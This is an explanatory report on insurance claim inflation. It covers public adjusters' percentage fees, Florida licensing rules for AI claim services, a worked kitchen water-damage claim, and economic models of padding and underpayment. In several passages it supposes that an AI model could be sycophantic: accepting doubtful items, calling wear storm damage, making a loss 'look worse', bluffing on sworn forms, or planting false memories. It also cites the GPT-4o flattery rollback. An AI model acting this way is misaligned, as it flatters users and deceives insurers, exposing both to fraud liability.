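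The official comments say that a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts to the other side, but can misrepresent something by adopting another person's statement while knowing it to be false. So a lawyer who knows that the rug never existed can't forward an inventory that lists it, even if the client wrote the inventory. The comments also say that, by convention, estimates of price or value and statements of what settlement a party would accept are ordinarily not statements of material fact.

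If a homeowner would accept $45,000 for a damaged kitchen, her lawyer can ordinarily tell the insurer that she won't take less than $60,000, because both sides understand this as bargaining. But the lawyer can't say that the cabinets were solid oak if he knows they were laminate. The English judges in *Orakpo* drew a similar line, tolerating a starting figure if the insurer could judge the loss for itself.

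The convention applies to negotiation, though, not to a sworn proof of loss. Bluffing is ordinary in a demand letter, but an assistant that has learned the habits of legal bargaining could also bluff in a sworn form, where it may be fraud.

### Does a percentage fee reward padding?

The argument for a percentage fee is that it gives the adjuster a reason to find everything the insurer owes under the policy. On a 20% fee, an adjuster who documents $5,000 of hidden water damage earns another $1,000, and the client keeps $4,000. The objection is that inventing $5,000 of damage would earn the adjuster the same fee. Adding an invented item to a claim also takes less work than documenting real damage, which can require opening a wall and calling in an engineer.

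The fee can put pressure on the client too. If the adjuster takes a share of the whole payment, the homeowner comes out ahead only if the payment rises by more than this:

*Break-even increase = fee rate ÷ (1 − fee rate)*

That works out to 11% for a 10% fee, about 18% for a 15% fee, and 25% for a 20% fee. Say the insurer would have paid $30,000 without help and pays $36,000 with it. A 20% fee on the whole amount is $7,200, which leaves the homeowner $28,800, less than she would have had on her own. If the insurer had already paid the $30,000 before she hired the adjuster, Florida would allow a fee only on the extra $6,000, and she would keep $34,800. The Florida rule therefore protects people who wait for the insurer's first payment, and it gives them less reason to inflate a claim just to cover the fee. (Whether adjusters do raise payments by this much is a question for the claims records.)

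A percentage fee can also make an adjuster do too little. If another week of work would recover $3,000 that the insurer owes, the adjuster earns $600 for it and may prefer to settle and move on. Padding is also risky for adjusters, who deal with the same insurers repeatedly and can lose their licenses over it. The public adjuster in *Chubb & Son, Inc. v. Consoli* inflated claims for his fee anyway. One conviction shows that a percentage fee can lead to padding, but not how often it does.

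Regulators have mostly responded by capping fees. The July 2024 text of NAIC's model act limits fees to 10% of a catastrophe settlement and 15% of any other. According to HSF Kramer's *NCOIL Advances Public Adjuster Model Law* (2024), the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a separate body of state lawmakers, uses the same limits in a model that a committee adopted in February 2024. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, backed NCOIL's model.

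Public adjusters disagreed about the caps. At NAIC's October 2024 meeting, Nancy Dominguez of the Florida adjusters' association argued that people with small claims tend to know least about insurance, and that a cap would take away their access to help. Anthony DiUlio of the Mid Atlantic association made a similar point. NAPIA supported the revisions and said it would accept a note that state markets differ.

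The objection about small claims is strong, since 15% of a $4,000 claim is $600, which may not pay for an inspection and a week of phone calls.

A fee cap also reduces the incentive to find real damage as much as the incentive to pad a claim. Lowering the fee from 20% to 10% cuts the reward for adding $5,000 of damage to a claim from $1,000 to $500, whether the damage is real or invented.

### Free help and the wish to please

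A free or flat-fee assistant removes this incentive because its developer earns the same whether the claim comes to $8,000 or $80,000. It also costs little to use on a small claim that a public adjuster would turn down. But the homeowner is slightly more tempted to pad the claim, because she keeps all the extra money instead of sharing it with an adjuster.

For AI assistants, the pressure to inflate claims may come from training rather than a fee. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that give them what they want. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. An assistant with the same tendency could accept a doubtful item in a claim, or describe ordinary wear as storm damage because the user seems to hope for it.

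If so, the bias would depend on the user's hints, because the assistant would be trying to please. A percentage fee, by contrast, rewards the adjuster for a larger payment whatever the client wants. The assistant might write a complete and accurate inventory for someone who asks for one, but make the loss "look worse" for someone who asks for that. This is an inference from how the systems learn, and only tests on actual claims could show how large the effect is.

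A software company that charges a share of the recovery has the same incentive to seek larger claims as a person paid that way. One that advertises how much extra its users receive also has a reason to tune its product toward larger claims. Florida's ban on misleading insurance advertising applies to "a public adjuster or any other person", so it could cover a software company's statements about its results.

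### When an AI service might need a license

In Florida, people who prepare insurance claims for pay generally need a license, even if they don't negotiate. The state defines a public adjuster as anyone who takes payment, in cash or in kind, to prepare, complete or file a policyholder's claim, whether directly or indirectly and however they describe the service. Negotiating a claim for pay also counts. Lawyers are exempt, as are people who only photograph or inventory damaged belongings and don't investigate, adjust or negotiate the claim.

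NAIC's July 2024 text is narrower on this point. It covers anyone who, for compensation, acts for or aids a policyholder in negotiating or settling a property claim, and anyone who advertises as a public adjuster. It doesn't list preparing a claim as a separate activity, although "aids" could extend to a demand letter. It also excludes motor claims, which Florida's definition does not.

Neither text mentions software. Applied to some likely services, they suggest the following, all of it inference:

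| Service | Florida | NAIC's July 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot helps a user draft her own letter | Probably outside, if nobody pays | Probably outside |
| Paid app only inventories belongings | Probably exempt | Probably outside |
| General chatbot subscription, used for a claim | Unclear | Probably outside |
| Paid service turns photographs into a finished claim | Probably needs a license | Unclear |
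| Service negotiates with the insurer for a fee | Needs a license | Needs a license, except for motor claims |

The third row is the hardest to classify. Nobody would call a company a public adjuster for selling word processors to people who use them to write claims. A general chatbot resembles a word processor when the homeowner supplies the facts and decides what to ask for, but it looks more like a preparer when she uploads her policy and some photographs and gets back a completed form. A regulator could argue from Florida's phrase "directly or indirectly" that the developer prepared the claim.

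A claims app that is free to homeowners would still be taking a serious risk in Florida if it relied on referral fees from roofers. Under Florida law, someone who accepts payment for referring a homeowner to a roofer, where insurance money would pay for the roof, commits unlicensed public adjusting even if they do no work on the claim. The fine can reach $10,000 per act, or $20,000 during a declared emergency.

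Penalties for unlicensed work are generally heavy. In Florida it is a third-degree felony, and each act is a separate offense, according to *Penalty for violation*, as reproduced by Public.Law. Under the July 2024 text of the model act, it is also a fraudulent insurance act. A company can avoid the problem by getting licensed, which the model act allows if the company designates a licensed public adjuster who is responsible for its compliance. An AI service could therefore operate with a human adjuster answerable for what it sends out.

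### What AI developers' own rules require

Developers of general AI assistants publish rules for them that resemble the professional codes. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, took its present general form in January 2026. It distinguishes the people Claude acts for from everyone else in a conversation. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. The constitution also lists not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional.

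The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay written at a user's request doesn't break them. That example isn't about insurance, so applying it to a claim takes some inference. Claude could write a letter arguing that the whole kitchen needs matching cabinets, because that is advocacy. But a letter saying that water reached cabinets the user has described as dry would deceive the insurer, whoever signs it.

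OpenAI covers the subject in two documents. One of them, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. Its honesty section mainly covers what the assistant tells its own user, and the rule on illicit behavior is the main protection for third parties such as insurers. Under the 2025 versions, once a user reveals an intention to break the law, the assistant should refuse help it would ordinarily give. The Model Spec also tells the assistant not to be sycophantic, which is relevant when a user wants to claim a doubtful item.

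OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit users from using its services for fraud or deceit, or for tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. Padding a claim violates the first prohibition. It is less clear whether detailed help with a claim violates the second. That probably depends on the same state definitions that decide whether the service needs an adjuster's license.

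All of these rules depend on what the assistant can know. If a user types that her sofa was vinyl and asks the assistant to write "leather", she is asking it to help her deceive the insurer, and both companies' rules point toward refusal. If she only types "leather", the assistant can't tell that the sofa was vinyl, though a public adjuster standing in her living room could.

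## A water-damage claim worked line by line

The claim and prices in this section are invented. On June 10, a supply pipe bursts inside a kitchen wall and soaks the floor. The homeowner shuts off the water, pays a firm to dry the room and reports the loss. Her deductible is $1,000. The insurer's adjuster inspects the damage briefly and writes an estimate for 120 square feet of plank flooring at $9 a square foot and $620 of drywall. The homeowner gives the estimate and her photographs to an AI assistant and asks whether anything is missing.

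### The policy terms

Most of the terms come from the Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3 Special Form* (2010), an edition of the HO-3. For building damage, the insurer first pays actual cash value. After the repair, it brings the total up to replacement cost, or to what the homeowner necessarily spent if that is less. The $1,000 deductible applies once to the whole loss, so she doesn't pay it again if she files a supplement later. The insurer doesn't pay for the burst pipe itself, and PropertyCasualty360's *Homeowners HO 00 03 03 22 Revisions Section I Perils Insured Against* (2022) shows the same rule in the newer edition. The insurer does pay to open and close the wall where a plumber has to reach the pipe, and the $620 for drywall includes that work.

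The example also depends on some assumptions:

- The policy has no shortcut for small repairs. The 2010 form has one for repairs under $2,500, rather than the $5,000 in the newer edition, and it would turn the first offer below into a single payment of $700.
- The policy or state law requires matching floors. The 2010 form covers only "that part of the building damaged", and the hallway floor in this example is dry.
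- The policy excludes leaks that continue for 14 days or more. The 2010 form has no express exclusion for a slow plumbing leak, but the law firm Marshall Dennehey, in *Constant or Repeated Seepage Over a Period of 14 Days or More*, says that almost every Florida homeowners policy has some version of one.
- The insurer may depreciate the whole installed price of the floor, including labor. The floor isn't carpet, which the HO-3 covers only at actual cash value.

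### From $700 to $5,520

The floor comes to 120 × $9 = $1,080. The adjuster judges that a third of the floor's useful life is gone and does not depreciate the drywall.

*Replacement cost = $1,080 + $620 = $1,700*

*Depreciation = $1,080 ÷ 3 = $360*

*First payment = $1,700 − $360 − $1,000 = $340*

*Final payment = $1,700 − $1,000 − $340 = $360*

So the insurer offers $700 in all. The assistant asks whether the planks continue into another room, whether the lower cabinets still open and close, and whether anyone charged for drying. The homeowner checks and finds that the planks run into the hallway without a seam, covering another 80 square feet, and that the bottoms of the lower cabinets have swollen. She also has a $900 invoice from the drying firm. A cabinet supplier quotes $3,200 for cabinets of the same grade, and she accepts that the old ones had lost half their value.

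| Line | Replacement cost | Depreciation | Actual cash value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen floor, 120 sq ft at $9 | $1,080 | $360 | $720 |
| Drywall | $620 | $0 | $620 |
| Hallway floor, 80 sq ft at $9 | $720 | $240 | $480 |
| Lower cabinets | $3,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Drying | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| Total | $6,520 | $2,200 | $4,320 |

*First payment = $4,320 − $1,000 = $3,320*

*Final payment = $6,520 − $1,000 − $3,320 = $2,200*

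The total is now $5,520, which is $4,820 more than the first offer. The increase equals the replacement cost of the three added lines because the insurer had already subtracted the full deductible from the first estimate. If the insurer has already sent the $340, it owes another $2,980 now and $2,200 after the repair.

This is claim maximization, and a large increase isn't suspicious in itself. Rough Notes' *Water, water everywhere* (2020) describes a real kitchen leak for which the insurer's adjuster estimated $10,853.49 and the owners proposed $31,600, nearly three times as much. The ratio in the invented claim is 3.8.

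The insurer is most likely to resist the hallway line. Without a matching requirement, it would owe nothing for the dry planks, and the total would fall to $4,800. PropertyCasualty360's *Making additional repairs without insurer's OK may not be covered* (2017) describes a flooded kitchen where the insurer's restoration company found one loose marble tile and priced only that tile's repair, because the rest of the floor was secure. The homeowner should therefore get the insurer to agree to the hallway work before anyone pulls up the floor, and should describe the hallway accurately as "dry, but continuous with the damaged floor".

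### A broken dishwasher and a better countertop

While pricing the job, the homeowner thinks of two more items. Her dishwasher stopped working in April, and a new one costs $800. She would also like to replace her laminate countertop with quartz, which would add $2,500. If she claimed both and the insurer believed her and paid in full, she would receive $8,820, more than a third of which she isn't owed under the policy.

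The dishwasher was broken before the pipe burst, so to claim for it, she has to say or imply that the water ruined a working machine. The $800 is also wrong, because the HO-3 covers appliances at actual cash value, and an old dishwasher would be worth less than a new one even if it worked.

Earlier damage of this kind cost a Florida homeowner her whole claim in *Mezadieu v. SafePoint Ins. Co* (2021). Jennifer Mezadieu claimed for a leak in an upstairs bathroom, using a consultant's estimate of $43,181.01 that included new kitchen cabinets. She later testified that a previous leak had damaged the cabinets, and that she had claimed for that leak with a different insurer. Her lawyer conceded that the estimate should not have included $11,000 for the kitchen and suggested striking that amount. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal instead upheld the loss of all coverage for the claim, because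 she had adopted the estimate as her own statement under oath. (The insurer had already denied the claim as long-term seepage, so she might have recovered nothing anyway.)

Judge Warner agreed with the result only because of the lawyer's concession. The judge pointed out that repairing a wet wall can easily mean removing cabinets the water never damaged. In the invented kitchen, "remove and refit the upper cabinets to replace wet drywall" could be a legitimate line item even though "replace water-damaged upper cabinets" would be false.

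Claiming the quartz countertop is inflation for a different reason. The HO-3 pays for material "of like kind and quality", and quartz is better than laminate. The homeowner can still upgrade during the repair if she pays the extra $2,500 herself. She can ask the contractor to price the two materials separately, then claim the laminate price if the old top can't go back on the new cabinets. She inflates the claim if she lists quartz as the counter she had, or knowingly leaves the price of the upgrade in a line that says only "replace countertop".

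### One sentence about the cause

Suppose instead that the pipe had been dripping since March, and the homeowner had been mopping up a damp patch every few days until the floor buckled on June 10. All five lines in the table could still be accurate, but the seepage exclusion would apply, and the insurer might owe nothing.

If she writes "A pipe burst in the kitchen wall on June 10", the same table produces $5,520. That false sentence is worth more than the dishwasher and the countertop together, even though it changes no prices and adds no items. She will also have to swear to it in the proof of loss.

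A real Florida claim shows how much a payment can depend on how long a leak lasted. In *Jose Rodriguez, et al. v. GeoVera Specialty Insurance Company*, a federal decision published by FindLaw, the insurer valued the interior damage from a roof leak at $6,077.73 but paid only $1,000 because it had decided that the leak lasted more than 14 days, and the policy capped payment for such leaks. The owners sued for the remaining $5,077.73.

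An assistant could write the false sentence without any request to lie. If the homeowner types only that a leak has ruined her kitchen, the assistant may describe it as "sudden and accidental", which is a stock phrase in insurance. The HO-3's clause on plumbing leaks requires an "accidental discharge" and doesn't include the word "sudden". The phrase doesn't settle how long a leak lasted, either. In *Whitely v. American Integrity*, before Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal, the owners' own expert described a "sudden and accidental plumbing leak" that had gone on for more than 14 days. A homeowner who knows about the damp patch should give the dates herself:

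> I noticed damp by the sink in March and mopped it up several times. The floor buckled on June 10, and a plumber found a split pipe that day. I don't know how much of the damage happened in the first two weeks.

The last sentence could increase her payout. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance policy didn't cover loss from water leak of 14 days* (2018) reports that a Florida appeals court held that an exclusion for leaks of 14 days or more did not clearly exclude damage from the first 13. She would have to claim that part of the loss specifically. In a later case, the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2022) noted that a claimant relying on the earlier decision had never alleged that its claim was for damage from the first two weeks.

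The insurer may also reject the false version after inspecting the damage. In *Mezadieu*, the insurer investigated and determined that the damage was consistent with at least six weeks of moisture before the reported date, not a one-time leak.

British insurers exclude gradual damage too, and what the owner noticed can decide the claim. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against British financial firms, describes one such dispute in *Ceiling collapse caused insured event insurer still declines claim*. A customer it calls Beatrice claimed after her kitchen ceiling fell in because a hidden pipe had leaked for some time. The insurer accepted that escaping water was an insured cause but refused to pay, partly because it thought she would have known about the leak long before she claimed. An owner who saw nothing should say so, but the homeowner with the mop can't truthfully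 say that.

### Harder drafting choices

**A high quote.** Suppose a second firm quotes $4,600 for the cabinets. The quote is genuine if the firm would do the work at that price and nobody asked it to add money, for example to cover the deductible. The homeowner can submit a genuine quote, and if she has replacement-cost coverage, it will mostly affect when she is paid. The insurer holds back half of $4,600 instead of half of $3,200, so her first payment rises by $700 to $4,020. If she then uses the cheaper firm, the final payment falls to $1,500 and her total is still $5,520. She keeps the extra $700 only if she never does the repair.

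Deciding what to do about the cheaper quote is harder. In *Anchor Property & Casualty Insurance Company vs Alex Trif and George Trif* (2021), Alex Trif swore to a hurricane loss of $103,809.68, including $52,800 for a roof, although his father had a roofer's quote of about $26,000. The jury found no fraud, and Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. It reasoned that contractors' estimates can differ widely, and that a jury could see this one as a mistake or as merely high. It also held that an insurer must prove intent when it alleges a false statement made after a loss, and declined to follow its own contrary remarks in *Mezadieu*, decided earlier that year.

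The Trifs kept their coverage only after a trial and an appeal, and the jury awarded them just $26,425. The lower quote left out the cost of replacing all the wood. If they had sent both quotes and explained that difference, they might have avoided much of the dispute. An assistant comparing two bids can check whether one leaves out work that the other includes.

The estimator in *Trif* replaced his software's roof price with $52,800, a figure of his own or a contractor's, and gave conflicting accounts of where it came from. A price that an AI assistant produces from memory is no easier to defend. If the assistant suggests $3,200 for cabinets but can't identify a product and a seller, the homeowner should treat the number as a placeholder. Until she has a quote, she can write "price to follow" or call the number a rough estimate.

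**A half-remembered item.** The homeowner threw out the contents of the corner cabinet and thinks there was a stand mixer in it. The HO-3 requires a proof of loss sworn "to the best of your knowledge and belief", so she can list something she believes she owned even if she can't prove it. LAFLA suggests asking friends and family for old photographs. If she is only guessing, she should leave the mixer out and add it later if she finds evidence. The assistant shouldn't repeatedly suggest that she owned one, since prompting can produce false memories.

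**A discontinued product.** The maker no longer sells her floor plank. The nearest current plank costs $11 a square foot, which adds $400 over 200 square feet. She can reasonably propose it because the insurer owes her a comparable floor. But she should mention any way in which the new plank is better, so that the insurer can decide whether it is comparable.

**An earlier repair.** She had the sink cabinet repaired after a leak in 2021. Under the policy, a past repair doesn't exclude the cabinet from coverage, but the insurer will want to know which damage is new. In *Mariana Gracia vs Security First Insurance Company* (2022), a homeowner testified that an inspection before she bought the house had found the roof "in good condition". The inspection report recorded roof leaks and water damage in areas consistent with those in her claim. The trial court ruled against her without a trial. Florida's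 Fifth District Court of Appeal reversed because the insurer had not proved that she meant to mislead, and she said she believed the storm damage was different. The reversal came more than five years after the storm and did not end the case.

Templates for claim letters often describe property as in excellent condition before the damage. An assistant that copies this wording could create the same problem for a homeowner who never mentioned the cabinet's history.

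| Case | Honest draft | Dishonest draft |
|---|---|---|
| Half-remembered mixer | "I believe there was a stand mixer in the corner cabinet. I have no photo or receipt, and I'm not sure of the brand." | "Professional stand mixer, two years old, destroyed by water." |
| Discontinued plank | "The maker no longer sells this plank. The closest I found costs $11 a square foot and is slightly thicker." | "The damaged floor was the maker's current $11 plank." |
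| Earlier repair | "This cabinet leaked in 2021. I had it repaired (invoice attached), and it was sound before June 10." | "The cabinets had no previous water damage." |

The dishonest drafts are shorter and more confident, and an assistant asked to make the honest ones "stronger" could easily make them resemble the dishonest ones. Asking for a clearer draft that keeps every "I believe" and "I'm not sure" would be safer.

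The homeowner thinks her loss is $6,520 before the deductible, but she wants to make an opening demand of $9,000 so that she has room to come down. She can honestly use the higher cabinet quote and the $11 plank if she believes each is a fair price for what she lost. Those two changes bring the total to $8,320. If she can only reach $9,000 by inventing a line or doubling the drying bill, she should stop at $8,320.

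She can also write "I would settle for $8,000", since a settlement figure doesn't have to equal her loss, but she can't write "My repairs will cost $9,000", which she doesn't believe.

If she inflates the claim, she can lose the valid part too. The law firm Colodny Fass, in *Appellate Court Recognizes that Inflated Repair Estimates Void Coverage*, describes a Florida case in which the jury valued the owners' drain repairs at $6,000 but also found that they had made a material misrepresentation. The judge awarded them nothing, and the appeal court agreed.

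### Questions to ask about each sentence

The homeowner can sort most of these choices by asking four questions about each sentence in the draft:

1. Did it happen?
2. Is the basis for the figure stated?
3. Is any uncertainty disclosed?
4. Would the sentence survive an examination under oath?

The dishwasher and the invented burst fail the first question, and rewording can't fix that. The second question matters most for prices. She can put a high figure in a letter if she names the contractor who supplied it, but a modest figure with no source needs more work. The third question keeps her honest about the mixer, and it also applies to the date a leak began.

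The fourth question is the most demanding because the homeowner has to explain each line herself. Under the HO-3, the insurer can examine her as often as it reasonably requires, with no other insured person in the room. If her husband is also insured, he could face the same questions separately.

The owners in the *Rodriguez* case faced questions of this kind at their depositions. Their public adjuster had prepared one claim for the roof leak and another for a later hurricane, and both estimates included several similar items, such as roof tiles, drywall and a dumpster. Marcee Rodriguez said nobody had explained to her why the dumpster was in both. Jose Rodriguez said he wasn't there to get paid twice and repeatedly deferred to the adjuster. Neither owner could properly explain the overlap, but the court denied the insurer's motion to void the policy for fraud.

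In the example claim, if the insurer asks about the hallway, the homeowner can answer that she looked and the planks run through the doorway without a seam. If her only answer for another line would be that the AI suggested it, she should check or delete that line before she signs.

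## Economic models of padding and underpayment

Picard's *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* describes two kinds of economic model. In costly state verification, the insurer can pay to check a claim, as when an adjuster opens a wall to look for wet insulation. In costly state falsification, the policyholder spends resources on making a false claim hold up. The second model fits padding better, because people tend to pad the lines that an insurer can't easily check, such as those for what was in a closet.

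### Paying less than a dollar for a dollar

Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, asked what contract an insurer should offer when only the claimant knows the loss and exaggerating it takes effort. Their answer is a contract that pays less than one extra dollar for each extra dollar claimed. A simplified version, with amounts in thousands of dollars, shows why:

- *x* is the true loss and *y* is the claim, so *y − x* is the padding.
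- *T(y) = a + by* is the payment. The insurer pays *b* extra dollars for each extra dollar claimed.
- *(k/2)(y − x)²* is what the padding costs the claimant in effort, false paperwork and worry. A higher *k* makes exaggeration harder.

The claimant adds padding until the next dollar costs her as much as it brings in, which happens when *k(y − x) = b*. So:

*Padding = b ÷ k*

If *k* is 1 and the insurer pays dollar for dollar, everyone pads by $1,000. The insurer expects this and charges a higher premium to cover it, so policyholders as a group gain nothing and waste effort worth *b²/2k* each. A lower *b* reduces the waste, but it also leaves the policyholder to bear part of an unusually large loss, which is the risk she bought insurance against. Let *A* stand for how much that risk matters to her. It rises with her dislike of risk and with how widely losses vary. The insurer then chooses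 *b* to minimize the two costs together:

*Total cost = b²/2k + (A/2)(1 − b)²*

*Best b = Ak ÷ (1 + Ak)*

This is always below 1. With *k* = 1 and *A* = 4, the insurer pays 80 cents per extra dollar claimed, and every claimant pads their claim by $800. If the average loss is $10,000 and the insurer sets *a* at $1,360, a claimant with an average loss receives exactly what she lost.

| True loss | Padded claim | Payment on the padded claim | Payment on an honest claim |
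|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $5,800 | $6,000 | $5,360 |
| $10,000 | $10,800 | $10,000 | $9,360 |
| $15,000 | $15,800 | $14,000 | $13,360 |

The last column is an addition to the model, in which everyone pads. Under the same terms, an honest person gets $640 less than a padder with the same loss. Lammers and Schiller (2010) point out that models of both kinds assume selfish, amoral people who weigh only expected gains and penalties.

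The insurer tolerates some padding here because the first dollar of it costs the claimant almost nothing, so only a *b* of zero would stop all padding. If every dollar of padding cost her at least 85 cents, perhaps because she hates lying, a *b* of 0.80 would be enough to stop it completely. *Insurance design and arson-type risks* (2021) reaches a similar result for policyholders who can make the damage itself worse. In its model, the best contract never tempts them to do so. If a contract did, the insurer could replace it with one that paid them directly what they would have ended up with after the extra damage.

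American homeowners' policies have no term like *b*. Under an HO-3, the insurer owes the full cost of a covered repair to the building, above the deductible and up to the limit. The insurer could therefore apply such a discount only when settling the claim, and on an honest claim that would be underpayment.

### Sprains, fractures and lost wages

Crocker and Tennyson (2002), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, modeled the settlement rather than the contract. They studied liability insurers, which pay people injured by the insurers' customers. In their model, the insurer underpays at the margin to deter exaggeration, but the expected cost of litigation limits how much it underpays. They tested the prediction that insurers will underpay most on the kinds of claim that are easiest to exaggerate, which appears in an earlier version of the paper (Crocker and Tennyson,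 1999).

According to the trade-press report *Study* (Hays, 2002), their data came from a 1987 Insurance Research Council survey in which 34 motor insurers reported on injury claims they had closed within a two-week period. Crocker said he left out states with no-fault insurance, which left nearly 13,000 claims. About three-quarters of them involved a sprain, and about a third included lost wages.

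The test compares how much the payment rose with each extra dollar of financial loss claimed. A doctor can usually confirm a fracture but may have to take the patient's word for a sprain. Lost wages need little paperwork, and a claimant can increase them by staying off work. University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud* gives the results:

| Type of claim | Extra payment for financial losses | Extra payment including general damages |
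|---|---|---|
| Sprain | $0.71 | $1.02 |
| Other injury | $0.78 | $1.54 |
| With lost wages | $0.71 | $1.03 |
| Without lost wages | $0.80 | $1.60 |

General damages cover pain and suffering, and their size usually depends on the financial loss. With general damages included, each extra dollar claimed brought in more than a dollar in every group. A fake dollar on a sprain claim roughly broke even, not counting the effort of faking it. A fake dollar on a fracture claim would have made a profit of about 54 cents, but fractures are hard to fake.

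The results fit the prediction, but they don't establish that insurers underpaid honest people. The survey recorded what claimants asked for and what insurers paid, but not the true loss, which an insurer can't observe. If people with sprains pad more and adjusters remove only the padding, the payment per claimed dollar will also be lower for sprains. The working paper says the findings are robust to alternative interpretations. Dave Snyder of the American Insurance Association, a trade group, told Hays that insurers had no conscious strategy to underpay. He said the data showed that insurers paid generously for serious injuries and less for those "subject to fraud". Crocker hadn't expected any insurer to admit to the practice.

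If fear of litigation limits the discount, insurers should pay more where a policyholder can sue them for bad faith. Asmat and Tennyson (2014) tested this in *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for “Bad Faith” Affect Insurance Settlements?*, using motor claims from 42 states between 1972 and 1997, a period when more states were allowing such lawsuits. In a paper published by NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, Tennyson concluded that the evidence suggests insurers challenge fewer disputable claims under this liability, and that claims costs rise as a result. She counts this as a drawback, though it benefits honest claimants whose claims only look disputable.

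### When the insurer can cheat too

In the falsification model, the insurer underpays only to control padding. In *Trust and Insurance Contracts*, Gennaioli, La Porta and colleagues (2022) built a model in which insurers also refuse valid claims to save money. They tested it on homeowners' insurance from one multinational company's subsidiaries in 28 countries, excluding the United States. Each subsidiary supplied figures for its whole home-insurance business and, with two small exceptions, the files of the first 20 claims it settled in 2013, 550 in all.

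On average, the company paid 61% of the amount claimed. Its own assessors valued the damage at 88% of the claim, after deductibles, and it then paid an average of 70% of the assessed value. About 53% of claimants received the full assessed value, 24% received about 70% of it, and 23% received nothing.

The company may not have been obliged to pay much of the missing 39%, so that figure doesn't measure underpayment. The most common reason it paid less than the assessed value was that the policy didn't cover the damage, which was the case for about a quarter of all claims. Missing evidence or a late claim was the reason for another 11%.

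In one of the water claims, a Swiss homeowner claimed $3,070 for a broken pipe and received a check for the full amount after 64 days. In another, an Italian homeowner claimed $1,285 for a broken heating valve and a wet wall. The company's assessor valued the damage at $546, and after months of argument the homeowner accepted $416, net of the deductible. The gap between the claim and the assessment could be due to padding, a low assessment or an honest disagreement, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

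In the model, an accident happens with probability *p*, and the policy then pays *t*. A customer can report an accident that never happened, and the insurer can deny one that did. If they disagree, the truth comes out with probability *v*, where ½ is a coin toss. A cheat therefore expects to gain *(1 − v)t*. Cheating also has a moral cost, which rises with the share of other people and firms who are honest, written *τ*. The cost is *τt/θ*, where *θ* varies at random and a low *θ* means a strong conscience. People and insurers stay honest when the moral cost is at least as large as the expected gain. If *F* gives the share with a *θ* below any given level, then in equilibrium:

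*τ = F(τ ÷ (1 − v))*

One solution is *τ* = 0, where everyone cheats and nobody feels bad about it. Under some conditions there is also a stable solution in which many people are honest, and more are honest when *v* is higher. The customers in this model invent whole accidents, so it applies to padding only by analogy. But it captures how more lying by customers makes it easier for insurers to refuse valid claims, and how those refusals make lying seem more acceptable.

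The premium that covers the insurer's costs, with no profit, is:

*Premium = [p + (1 − 2p)(1 − τ)(1 − v)]t + (1 − τ)K*

Here *K* is the cost of dealing with a dishonest customer or an angry one. Suppose *p* is 10%, *t* is $10,000, *v* is ½ and *K* is $500. If everyone is honest, the premium is $1,000. If 10% on each side cheat, it rises to $1,450. An honest customer can then expect only $950 back on average, because the insurer sometimes refuses a valid claim and gets away with it. Of the $500 difference between the premium and the expected payout, $450 goes to people who invented accidents and $50 goes to handling disputes.

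Gennaioli and colleagues measured trust by the share of people in each country who say that "most people can be trusted". They controlled for income per head and for how quickly the courts work. Where trust was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between France and Japan, the rejection rate was 0.67 standard deviations lower, the share of the claim paid was 0.47 higher, and the premium for a given amount of cover was 0.58 lower. The links with payments and rejections were stronger for theft, which is hard to verify. These are correlations across about 25 countries, so something else about high-trust countries could explain them. Insurers that pay reliably might also make people more trusting.

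### Who pays for a general discount

Suppose 100 homeowners each lose $10,000, and half of them claim $12,000. The insurer can't tell the two groups apart, but it knows roughly how much padding to expect. To keep its total payments at the true $1 million, it pays about 91 cents for each dollar claimed. Each padder gets $10,909 and each honest claimant gets $9,091, so each honest claimant in effect gives $909 to a padder.

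If the insurer paid every claim in full instead, it would need another $100,000. With one claim for every 20 policies, that would add $50 to each of 2,000 premiums. A general discount keeps premiums down by shifting the cost of padding from all policyholders to honest claimants.

Crocker acknowledged to Hays that some legitimate claims might be underpaid, but said it made economic sense to pay less on unverifiable claims and keep rates low for most policyholders. He compared this to charging all 24-year-old men a high motor premium even though some of them drive well. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a young driver knows the premium before he buys the policy, while an honest claimant learns about the reduced payment after a loss.

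### Padding as a correction for low offers

A policyholder who expects the insurer to take 20% off might claim $12,500 to receive the $10,000 she is owed. She could say that this only corrects for a low offer. There is some support for this in the falsification model, where a padder with an average loss receives exactly $10,000, while an honest claimant is left $640 short.

But the padder breaks even only because everyone else pads by the same amount. If a share *s* of claimants pad by a rate *g* and the insurer discounts every claim to break even, a padder receives:

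*Payment = true loss × (1 + g) ÷ (1 + sg)*

This equals the true loss only when *s* is 1. If any claimants are honest, the padder gets more than she is owed, at their expense.

She would also have to know the discount in advance. At the multinational's average payout of 61%, she would need to claim 64% more than her loss. But more than half of its customers received the full assessed value, and padding wouldn't have helped the 23% who received nothing, at least where the policy didn't cover the damage. Padding could help only if the insurer reduced the amount and the assessor missed the false items.

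The argument for padding is strongest when an insurer underpays to save money, whatever its customers do. A policyholder has a real grievance against such an insurer, and the trust model allows for it. But the same model suggests that good evidence is a better response than padding, because it raises *v* and with it her chance of winning a dispute over a valid claim. An invented item gives the insurer a legitimate reason to refuse, and she can lose the valid part of the claim too, as happened in *Galloway*. The argument may explain why people pad and feel justified, but it doesn't show that any particular padder receives only what the policy owes.

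### What cheap drafting could change

None of these models includes an AI assistant, so what follows is an inference from them. An assistant could make it easier both to document a true loss and to exaggerate it.

A homeowner will list an item if the extra payment is worth more to her than the effort of documenting it. If the insurer pays 80 cents per dollar claimed, a $300 lamp brings in $240. If documenting the lamp would take time she values at $250, she leaves it out, which is under-claiming. If an AI assistant reduces that to $60, she includes the lamp and receives a larger payment without anyone lying.

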